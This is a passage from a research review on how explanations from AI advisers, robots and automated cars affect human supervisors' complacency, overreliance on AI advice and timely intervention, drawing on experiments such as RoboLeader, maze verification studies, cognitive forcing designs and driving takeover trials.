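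Other measures could help to separate them. Someone who stops checking should decide faster, feel less hurried and have more attention for other tasks, while someone who is struggling should take longer, feel more pressure and do worse on those tasks. The last two columns show the change in averages from an undated reason to a dated one.

| Measure | If people stopped checking | If the information overwhelmed them | First experiment | Second experiment |
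|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time before accepting a wrong proposal | Shorter | Longer | 6.1 s → 7.9 s | 14.4 s → 12.4 s or 15.7 s |
| Reported time pressure | Lower | Higher | 62 → 46 | 51 → 46 |
| Score on questions about the surroundings | Higher | Lower | 0.10 → 3.85 | 2.25 → 1.55 |
| Threats spotted on the cameras | More | Fewer | 45 → 45 | 48 → 40 |

In the first experiment, people with a dated reason felt less time pressure and knew more about their surroundings (p = 0.019). Both results suggest that they had shifted attention from RoboLeader's proposals to their other work, as complacent supervisors do. One additional number is also unlikely to have overwhelmed them. But they didn't spot more threats, and they took somewhat longer to accept wrong proposals, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087).

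The second experiment gives more support to the overload explanation. People given a dated reason now had to deal with several ages and weights, and they spotted fewer threats than people given an undated one (p = 0.052). But they did not report more time pressure.

The army report treats short decision times as a possible sign of complacency, but this interpretation is hard to apply consistently. In the first experiment, people accepted wrong proposals fastest when they had an undated reason, yet they also missed the fewest errors in that condition. Only 11 people in that condition accepted any wrong proposals, so a few quick decisions could account for the average. People can also make a wrong decision quickly because they misremember a message and feel sure of it.

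The report gives two different averages, 12.4 and 15.7 seconds, for how long people in the second experiment took to accept wrong proposals when the reason had dates. The lower average is shorter than the time with an undated reason, which fits complacency, while the higher one is longer, which fits difficulty in using the information. The higher average also has a much wider spread, so one or two very slow decisions may explain the gap between the two figures. Either way, the decision times cannot distinguish between complacency and difficulty in using the information.

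Reports of effort are also inconclusive. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* that the ambiguous additional information increased effort. But in the army report's figures for the first experiment, average effort rose only from 71 to 72 when the reason included a date, and it was highest, at 76, when people received no reason.

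In the second experiment, the researchers also looked for traits that predicted mistakes. People with less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, accepted more wrong proposals (p = 0.029), which fits the overload account. Among people who received reasons, those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct proposals and trusted RoboLeader less. This doesn't clearly support the complacency account, because high scorers were worse at judging proposals in general, not just too willing to accept them. Neither trait predicted missed errors in the first experiment.

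### What eye movements add

Eye movements provide a more direct test, because someone who has stopped checking should look less at the information needed to catch an error. The army report's eye measures are too general for this. It gives pupil size, the number of times people fixed their gaze on something and how long each fixation lasted, but averages them over whole half-hour missions, of which the few seconds before a decision are a small part.

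None of these measures differed significantly between the conditions in the first experiment. In the second, people who received reasons had smaller pupils than those who did not (p = 0.045), which suggests less mental effort. Dated and undated reasons did not differ significantly.

In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) instead analysed where on the screen people looked during what appears to be the first experiment. They concluded that people given no reason were probably complacent, whereas those given a dated reason were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. In the army report from the same year, the same four researchers say that the additional information encouraged complacency.

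Where people look is better evidence of checking than how long they take, so overload or confusion deserves more weight as an explanation of the first experiment than it gets in the army report. Gaze is still imperfect evidence, because people can look at a message without taking it in.

The date could also have misled people who were paying attention and had plenty of time. The experimenters explained that it showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but they didn't say how to use it. Some participants may have taken "one hour" to mean that the report was fresh and therefore reliable. Others may have realised that a newer message from command should override it. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that people may have weighed the date differently. They could have tested this by comparing wrong acceptances after one-hour-old reports with those after six-hour-old reports.

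The three problems would have different remedies. A reminder to check might help people who had stopped checking, and a shorter message might help those who had too much to read. For people who had misunderstood the date, one sentence of instruction might be enough, such as "Any later message from command takes priority."

### A robot that makes visible mistakes

RoboLeader's proposals looked much the same whether they were right or wrong. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) later examined how people respond when they can see an agent make a mistake.

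According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), participants watched simulated soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, while the robot sometimes misunderstood events and acted wrongly. The robot always explained its actions and their expected outcomes, and in some trials it also explained the reasoning behind its decisions.

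Seeing the robot make a mistake affected people's judgments more than seeing its reasoning did. People who had seen a mistake rated the robot as less reliable and trusted it less, regardless of what it had revealed about its reasoning. Their reliability ratings recovered slowly if it made no further mistakes, but they remained less confident in those ratings for the rest of the trials. More insight into the robot's reasoning increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

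This suggests that an explanation does not easily remove the suspicion that follows a visible mistake. The result doesn't show that suspicion improves supervision, because participants only evaluated the robot and could not stop it. They might have become better at recognising its next mistake, or just more willing to interrupt it. And in RoboLeader's task, people who missed a message from command had little chance of noticing the mistake that followed.

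### Reasons without content

An explanation might reassure people even if it tells them nothing. To test this, an experimenter could give one group no reason, another a real reason, and a third an empty one, such as "Change recommended because another route is preferable". If people accepted more wrong proposals with the empty reason than with none, the presence of a reason would have made them less critical.

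The RoboLeader experiments did not include an empty reason. In the first experiment, a real reason cut missed errors by almost two thirds, so giving a reason does not always make people less critical. But "Dense Fog" also tells the supervisor which of command's messages to remember, and this benefit could have outweighed some reassurance from simply being given a reason.

The age of the report comes closest to an empty detail because participants weren't told how to use it, but it still had some meaning and appeared alongside a real reason. A study could replace it with something irrelevant, such as the message's serial number. If people then missed just as many errors, the meaning of the age would probably not be the cause.

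People may not object to an uninformative reason. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study did not give lower ratings to explanations that fitted only another agent, and Grigorev accepted an almost empty reason for "terraform destroy". However, ratings and a single accident cannot show that such reasons make people check less.

### How well the evidence supports complacency

The best-supported harmful effect is fairly narrow. In the first experiment, busy supervisors missed more errors when a useful reason came with a detail they had not learned to use. The evidence is one comparison between two groups of 20 people, although the researchers had predicted the direction and the second experiment's results tended in the same direction. The dissertation and the conference papers appear to analyse the same participants, so their agreement does not independently confirm the result.

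These experiments don't provide good evidence that a detailed explanation is worse than none. In the first, people missed 2.65 errors on average with a dated reason and 3.25 without a reason. The data are compatible with a dated reason leading to anything from about two fewer missed errors to one more. In the second, people missed slightly more errors with a dated reason than with none, but this could also be chance.

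The people who missed more errors also may not have checked less. Loft and colleagues found a drop in verification, which is more direct evidence of reduced checking, but checking less may be sensible if an explanation lets people judge the proposal with less effort. To establish that an explanation causes harmful complacency, an experiment would have to show that the explanation made the same people check less and miss more errors.

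The conditions in these experiments were also unusual. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, far more often than most agents people would use. Participants had trained for about an hour and a half, had several other tasks, and could catch errors only by remembering information from elsewhere on the screen. People who oversee one agent and can consult its records at any time may find additional detail easier to use. The RoboLeader results are a more relevant warning for people who oversee several agents at once.

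## Why explanations help only when they make checking easier

A supervisor may miss an error because checking seemed like more effort than it was worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats overreliance as the result of this kind of choice. Someone who receives an AI system's answer can accept it, which takes no effort but is sometimes a mistake, or she can check it or work out the answer herself. People weigh the extra time and effort against what they gain from being right, though not necessarily consciously.

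On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that in many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

### How cheap a check has to be

Their experiments used mazes with four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Any explanation gave the AI's route from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

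Suppose that naming the right exit is worth 50 cents to someone, and that she would pay 30 cents to avoid the effort of solving a large maze. She can check the AI's route by following it, which she would pay 15 cents to avoid if the route comes as written directions, but only 2 cents if it is drawn on the maze. One time in five, she finds an error and has to solve the maze herself, which adds 6 cents on average. For a small maze, the amounts are 3 cents for solving it, 4 cents for following written directions and 1 cent for following a drawn route. These hypothetical figures assume that she never makes a mistake when she checks or solves a maze.

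| What she does | Average gain, large maze | Average gain, small maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the proposed exit | 40 cents | 40 cents |
| Solves the maze unaided | 20 cents | 47 cents |
| Follows written directions, solves the maze if they fail | 29 cents | 45.4 cents |
| Follows a drawn route, solves the maze if it fails | 42 cents | 48.4 cents |

In the large maze, a person does best to ignore the written directions and accept the AI's answer, so she misses every error. With the drawn route, her best choice is to check the answer, and she catches every error. The small maze is easy enough to solve that she would catch every error without any explanation, so the drawn route only saves her a little effort.

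More generally, let B be the value of a right answer, s the effort of solving the problem, k the effort of checking, and r the share of the AI's answers that are right. Checking is better than accepting when

k < (1 − r) × (B − s).

For the large maze, the limit is 0.2 × (50 − 30), or 4 cents. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.2 cents, and even the drawn route would not be worth following. Explanations from a more reliable agent therefore have to be much easier to check, unless the stakes also rise. The formula also includes only the person's own gain. A supervisor who doesn't suffer the consequences of a missed error may check less than the people who do would want.

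### The maze experiments

The first experiment had 340 participants, half of whom saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. People who saw only the proposed exit accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). The drawn route made no clear difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50). The estimate for medium mazes also leaned towards a reduction, so the benefit may grow gradually with difficulty. In hard mazes, the route also made people more accurate overall, which suggests they weren't just rejecting all of the AI's answers more readily.

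Vasconcelos and colleagues then recruited another 170 people and gave them the route in words ("left, left, up, right"). In both medium and hard mazes, these participants accepted more wrong exits than people who had seen the route drawn. This comparison is less reliable than the first because the researchers recruited the two groups separately rather than assigning people to them at random.

The third experiment made errors in hard mazes as obvious as possible. For 15 people, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. With so few participants, up to about 18% of people might still accept one occasionally. An AI system that could mark where its route crossed a wall could also have rejected its own answer, so in practice a separate checking program would probably have to add the mark, and the supervisor would then be relying on that program.

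In the fourth experiment, each of 114 people solved some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, and the drawn route again reduced overreliance. The effect of the bonus is the best evidence that people were choosing whether to check, because a bonus does not make a maze easier. The other results could also mean that people always tried to check but could only find the errors when the route made them visible.

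The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Seventy-six participants repeatedly chose between working with the AI's proposal alone for 100 credits and working with the proposal and an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. The published formula for adjusting the offers does not quite match the described procedure, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact amounts.

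The five experiments, with 731 people in all, support the account well for mazes. But each explanation gave the AI's exact route, and most real explanations are less complete. The account can also fit almost any result if researchers estimate afterwards how much effort the task and the explanation required. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in one earlier study because one of its tasks was too easy and the explanations for another were too complicated. That may be right, but nobody had measured the effort either required.

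### Do explanations persuade people whatever they contain?

A rival account is that people don't examine explanations closely enough to weigh anything. They take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or they fix on the proposed answer and look for reasons to agree with it, which psychologists call anchoring. Explanations would then make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

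The best evidence for this claim comes from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so nobody could do well just by following it. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

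People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either the AI or unaided people, but adding explanations did not help further. In the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI's answer was explained. In both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

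The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people did about 5% better with an explanation than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

These results show that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, but they don't show that the content is irrelevant. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. In the reviews, the highlighting marked phrases that supported the AI's answer. If a review began with praise and ended with disappointment, someone who read only the highlighted praise would reach the wrong conclusion. When the researchers also highlighted phrases that supported the opposite answer, people were less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure. This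 did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, possibly because people who doubt an answer still have to find a better one.

The written maze directions provide a more direct test of whether having an explanation is reassuring in itself. If it were, people given directions they found laborious to follow would have accepted more wrong exits than people given no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference between these groups, although the comparison was exploratory and the groups were also recruited separately.

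The kind of explanation also seems to matter. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made predictions with an AI's help. Showing them how much each feature had contributed to the AI's answer increased overreliance, while showing them two similar past cases, with the AI's answer and the true one for each, reduced it.

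Participants overrode the AI when they had their own strong view of the answer, when the explanation relied on features they thought unimportant, or when they recognised a kind of case that the AI might handle badly. A similar case that the AI got wrong is direct evidence of such a weakness. However, the study was small, most participants had graduate degrees, and thinking aloud may have made them more attentive than usual.

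Both accounts are probably partly right. People can treat an explanation as a sign of competence when examining it takes too much work, and examine it when the answer is easy to check or the stakes are high. But the accounts suggest different remedies. Designers should make checking easier if it is too laborious, whereas people who don't examine explanations even when they could need something that makes them think about what they are reading.

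### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested similar measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on people receiving AI advice. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right on 75% of the meals, suggested replacements and estimated how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour.

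In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Three other designs forced them to do something first:

- On demand: they had to click to see the AI's suggestion.
- Update: they made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- Wait: they looked at the meal for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

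| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A rough calculation from these averages implies that when the AI was right, accuracy was lower with forcing, at about 67%, than with the ordinary designs, at about 72%. Over 100 meals, people using forcing would have got about five more right where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. Forcing is worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

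Every AI design included an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether forcing made people use their time to think to read it more carefully or just made them rely more on their own judgement.

Forcing designs also take more effort and are less convenient to use. People rated them as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They liked and trusted them slightly less, but the differences in liking and trust were not statistically significant. Participants who liked or trusted the system more did worse when its advice was wrong.

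A 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions would also add 50 minutes. Forcing may favour people who enjoy demanding mental work. On meals where the AI was wrong, the rate at which these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while the rate for the others rose from 3% to 6%. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler task of identifying the ingredient.

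### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but someone who is shown a route can quickly see whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match may take a very long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

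The same type of explanation can therefore work for one question and fail for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence that says so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five cases where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. But Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, and the right classification is not always obvious. For example, they count written reasons as verifiable in some question-answering tasks but not in others.

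Even an explanation that people can check may support only one kind of conclusion. A route drawn through a maze to the exit proves that a way out exists, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, and a careful supervisor may then intervene needlessly. Fok and Weld point out that it can also be wrong for a plausible reason, so that the supervisor finds nothing in the explanation to object to.

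They also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. Showing a route to one exit would not help much, because the person would still have to examine the other two. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, although people would still have to trust that no shorter routes existed. Similarly, an agent may give a good reason for its chosen action without showing how the alternatives compare.

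Checking the advice also has to take less work than solving the problem without it. In the vehicle experiments, the fuller display did not lead people to reject more wrong advice, perhaps because comparing the display with the map took about as much effort as doing the calculation themselves. RoboLeader's short reasons may have helped because they made checking easier.

On this view, an explanation does not need to be faithful, that is, to describe accurately how the AI reached its answer. A route through the maze is just as useful if the AI guessed the exit and worked out the route afterwards. Fok and Weld limit this claim to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. A supervisor who will work with the same agent for months needs that understanding to decide what to check.

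They also criticise the usual definition of overreliance, which depends on whether the AI's answer turned out to be wrong. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even on the rare occasions it is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate when the AI is likely to do better than the person. For a supervisor, the harm from each kind of mistake matters too.

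### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, the average effect of combining them was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, it was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide a task between people and AI.

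That conclusion is reasonable for the average explanation, but the analysis did not separate explanations that make checking easier from those that don't. If most don't make checking easier, as the studies sorted by Fok and Weld suggest, a few useful ones would barely change the average. The analysis also used overall performance, so it would miss an effect if people accepted more good advice but rejected less bad advice, and the two changes cancelled out.

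*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same 74 papers, looking at whether participants found out if their decisions had been correct. People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when participants had both explanations and this feedback, and worse when they had explanations but no feedback. Feedback may teach people when an explanation is a good guide to the answer. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the paper calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

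The newest evidence appears more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produces text or images. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where it provided an explanation (p = 0.002). In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people working with AI still did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

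This finding does not show that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is better at the task than the person, an explanation that merely persuades her to accept its answers will also improve her performance. The comparison is exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Studies with explanations may also differ from those without them in other ways that affect the result.

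### From single answers to continuing supervision

Most of these experiments treat each decision as separate, but people's behaviour changes over a long series. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues examined this by asking 47 people to read 50 short biographies and choose each subject's occupation with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five.

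Overreliance rose as the series went on. Among people who did all the tasks in one session, the fitted share of wrong answers accepted rose from about 47% at the start to 60% at the end. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain why they got faster, but not why they missed more errors.

The researchers expected shorter sessions to help, so they gave some participants only five biographies per session, with sessions at least an hour apart, but these participants accepted more wrong answers on average. Overreliance fell slightly over the series among those in this group who had no explanations, but the groups were too small for this to be strong evidence. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter ones may have been no less tiring. It is therefore unclear whether people grew tired of the tasks or came to trust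 the AI more.

Many experiments on AI advice, including those by Bansal and by Buçinca and their colleagues, use 20 to 50 decisions in a row. Overreliance grows over such a series, so these experiments may exaggerate it for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day. A long series is realistic for someone who approves an agent's actions all afternoon, and this growth resembles the decline among Anthropic's testers as they answered more permission prompts.

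Earlier decisions can also have the opposite effect on later ones. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, so they rejected good advice later. An explanation that exposes an early error might therefore cause needless interventions afterwards, which an experiment with a single decision could not detect.

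The cost-benefit account should also apply to continuing supervision, though nobody has tested it there with the maze method. A supervisor who finds an error often doesn't have to solve the problem herself, because she can tell the agent to try again. This lowers s in the formula and makes checking more worthwhile. But she also has to check many more actions, most of them correct, which lowers the expected benefit of each check. If each explanation takes ten seconds to verify, a thousand take nearly three hours.

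Cognitive forcing carries over less well to supervising agents. Designers can require a pause or an independent judgement before a supervisor approves a plan, but the supervisor can't judge every step independently while the agent is running. People under time pressure may also lose the benefit of judging independently if they see the AI's answer first. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure who saw the AI's answer from the start decided faster than those who saw it later, but accepted more wrong answers. Without time pressure, when they saw the answer made no significant difference.

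## How explanations affect when people step in

The simulated vehicles waited for the participant to choose, but an agent already at work keeps going while its supervisor reads or listens to an explanation. The explanation helps her step in sooner only if it saves more time than it takes.

### The steps before an intervention

To stop an agent in time, a supervisor has to look at what it is doing, notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide how to respond, and act. An explanation mainly shortens the steps between looking and acting. It can do little for a supervisor who is looking elsewhere, and it cannot speed up a physical action such as braking.

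A factor that speeds up one step of a takeover may not speed up the next. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked back at the road sooner after the car asked them to take over. But awareness explained little more about how soon they took control once another factor was accounted for.

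*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in Delft in which a car travelling at 100 km/h asked the driver to take over when it was 7 seconds, or 194 metres, from a collision ahead. If the obstacle is stationary and the driver brakes hard (at 8 metres per second squared), the car needs about 48 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within about 5.3 seconds of the request. The times in the table are hypothetical and assume that the driver hears the whole reason before looking up.

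| Seconds spent on | No reason | Short reason | Long reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the reason | 0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Looking at the road | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noticing the obstacle | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Understanding the situation | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Deciding what to do | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaching the brake | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 4.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Result | Stops 13 m short | Stops 35 m short | Hits the obstacle at 65 km/h |

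The long reason gives the driver the best understanding but causes a crash. If the car had given the same reason before the request, she would have needed only 3 seconds afterwards and stopped 63 metres short. Real drivers can listen and look at the same time, so a long message would delay them less, though it might still delay them somewhat.

Drivers often have only a few seconds to take over. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers, in which drivers had 6.4 seconds on average and reacted after 3.0. It also cites an experiment in which drivers given 5 seconds reacted faster than those given 7 but took over less well, so a short takeover time doesn't necessarily mean a good takeover.

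### Explaining what the car is about to do

In some of the best-known driving experiments, researchers did not ask anyone to take over. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. The students steered, but the car braked by itself when a hazard such as a jaywalker or debris appeared. Depending on the group, a voice announced the action ("Car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing. The message was meant to prepare the driver for the braking, and the two came about a second apart.

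Students who heard only the action ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. If the voice did not announce the action, giving the reason made no difference. Collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time did not differ significantly.

One difference of this size among six measures is only moderate evidence. It is also a difference in steering over a whole drive, which doesn't directly show how soon people respond to a particular event. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive. That would be a form of complacency, but the researchers did not measure where drivers looked or how quickly they reacted.

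The paper also reports that drivers felt worst when they heard both messages, which was when they drove most safely. This result is less certain because the published scores run in the opposite direction to the scale the paper describes.

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied when the explanation came. Each of the 32 participants took four simulated drives in a fully automated car, and each drive included three unexpected events. The car gave no explanation in one drive. In the other three, it explained its actions 7 seconds before acting, within a second after acting, or before asking the driver to approve the action. A typical early explanation was that an oversized vehicle was blocking the road and the car was slowing down.

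People trusted the car most when it explained its actions before taking them. Giving an explanation, regardless of timing, did not increase trust, since trust was no higher in the early-explanation and late-explanation drives combined than in the drive without an explanation. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four drives.

These results concern attitudes only. The researchers told participants they would not need to take over, and nobody did. People could refuse an action in the approval drive, but the car proposed only reasonable actions, so they had no need to refuse any. Early explanations may make people more comfortable with a car that drives well, but this experiment cannot show whether they would also make people slower to stop a car that is about to do something wrong.

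### Explaining why the driver must take over

A driver who receives a request to take over knows that an intervention is needed. Experiments with such requests can show how soon and how well people step in, but not whether they would notice an error that the machine has not detected, which is the hardest part of supervision.

Du and colleagues describe one of these experiments, which Körber and others published in 2018. The car gave its explanation only after it had requested the takeover. People said they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers better, but the explanation did not significantly increase their trust or acceptance. An explanation given after the driver has taken control can only help with later takeovers.

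Wiehr and colleagues compared explaining a handover when it happens with explaining it earlier. Their 23 participants played a puzzle game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone was the signal to take over. In one drive they heard only the beep, and in another the car explained the situation immediately after it. In the other two, a voice warned them 15 seconds before the beep that a handover was coming, and in one of these it also explained why.

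Sixteen people ranked the beep alone last, and 13 ranked the early warning with an explanation first. But adding the explanation to the early warning did not significantly change the rankings, so people may have mainly valued the extra time. They reported much less time pressure with the early warning alone (2.5 out of 20) than with the beep alone (6.6). With an explanation, whether early or late, the score was between 5 and 6.

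The explanations were long. One described another car's erratic lane changes, suggested that its driver might be ill or drunk, and then told the participant to take over. Its English version has 35 words, which would take about 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. If the car started speaking at the beep, the explanation would have lasted almost the entire handover period. One participant knew from the beep to take over, but then forgot because the explanation was distracting.

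The published results cover preferences, trust and workload, but not takeover time or driving quality. Wiehr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers responded faster and kept more time between themselves and the obstacle when they received an early explanation of a suitable manoeuvre. Because the explanation included what to do, it may have saved drivers time in deciding as well as in understanding.

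Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, measured takeover time. Thirty people rode in a simulated car with a small robot that announced events and asked them to take over when the car reached its limits, for instance in fog. The robot said what was happening and why on the first drive, but left out the why on the second, when drivers could ask for more.

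Giving the reason unprompted made no detectable difference to takeover time (p = 0.91). But takeover time was measured from when the robot finished saying "please take over", so it excluded any time drivers spent listening before that point. The order of the drives could have hidden an advantage of hearing the reason, because practice may have made people faster on their second drive.

Accuracy mattered more. Half the participants received information from the robot that was wrong one time in three. They took 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those who received only correct information (p = 0.037). Taylor and colleagues suggest that the drivers needed the extra time to look for confirmation. At 100 km/h, a car covers 25 metres in those 0.9 seconds, which is more than the 13 metres to spare in the example without a reason. A good supervisor should check a doubtful explanation,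 but doing so takes time she may not have.

The quality of the takeovers changed little. Drivers with the unreliable robot reached a slightly higher top speed when it had given reasons (about 90 km/h, compared with 85), but their steering did not differ significantly. Taylor and colleagues see the higher speed as a sign of overconfidence, although one difference among several measures is weak evidence.

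They also argue that reasons led drivers to trust the unreliable robot too much. When the robots gave only basic information, drivers with the unreliable robot complied with fewer takeover requests than drivers with the reliable one. When the robots gave reasons, there was no such difference. But the requests came when the car had reached its limits, so complying was the right response even if some of the details were wrong. The reasons may therefore have prevented missed interventions. The comparison also rests on only nine refused requests in the whole experiment.

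More information does not guarantee that drivers know more about the road, either. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with no information in an online experiment with 225 people. Participants' own ratings were higher with the information, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation. They watched on ordinary monitors, so the experiment does not show how well they would have taken over.

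### Alerts about where to look

An alert directs the supervisor's attention to a problem, and an explanation helps her understand it. Takeover requests often combine the two, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024), in *Show Me What's Wrong*, tested alerts almost in isolation. People watched three or six simulated robots follow planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one robot began to drift off its path. If nobody redirected it within six seconds, it either returned to its path on its own or stopped. In half of the sessions, an orange warning icon, with no explanation of the drift, appeared beside the robot's name in a list.

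The analysis covers 21 people and excludes one other participant, who preferred to watch the robots without intervening. The warnings cut the average time people took to respond to a drifting robot by 2.1 seconds with six robots (p < 0.001) and by 1.0 second with three (p = 0.020). With the warnings, the median number of robots that stopped completely in a six-robot session fell from two to zero.

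The number of times people redirected a robot did not differ significantly between the conditions, so the warnings improved supervision mainly by making people intervene earlier. Counting interventions would not have shown this improvement. The practical gain was small because most faults lasted only a few seconds. With six robots, warnings raised people's scores by about 170 points out of a possible 9,000.

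An alert was enough here because every problem looked the same and had the same solution, which was to select the robot and click on its path. A supervisor who had to decide whether to restart a robot, reroute it or send a technician would also need to know what had gone wrong. The warnings were also always correct. With false alarms, people might have redirected robots needlessly or started to ignore the icons.

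Alerts also have to come at the right time. Bahodi and colleagues cite research showing that late alerts lose their usefulness. They also cite a driving study in which people had less confidence in a system that often warned them early of a skid, possibly because these people thought it could not recognise a real danger.

### Watching a web agent

People who supervise software agents rarely get such clear signals. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people oversee an agent on websites with dark patterns, which are designs meant to manipulate users. Examples include pre-ticked boxes and optional sign-up forms that look compulsory. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on eight others.

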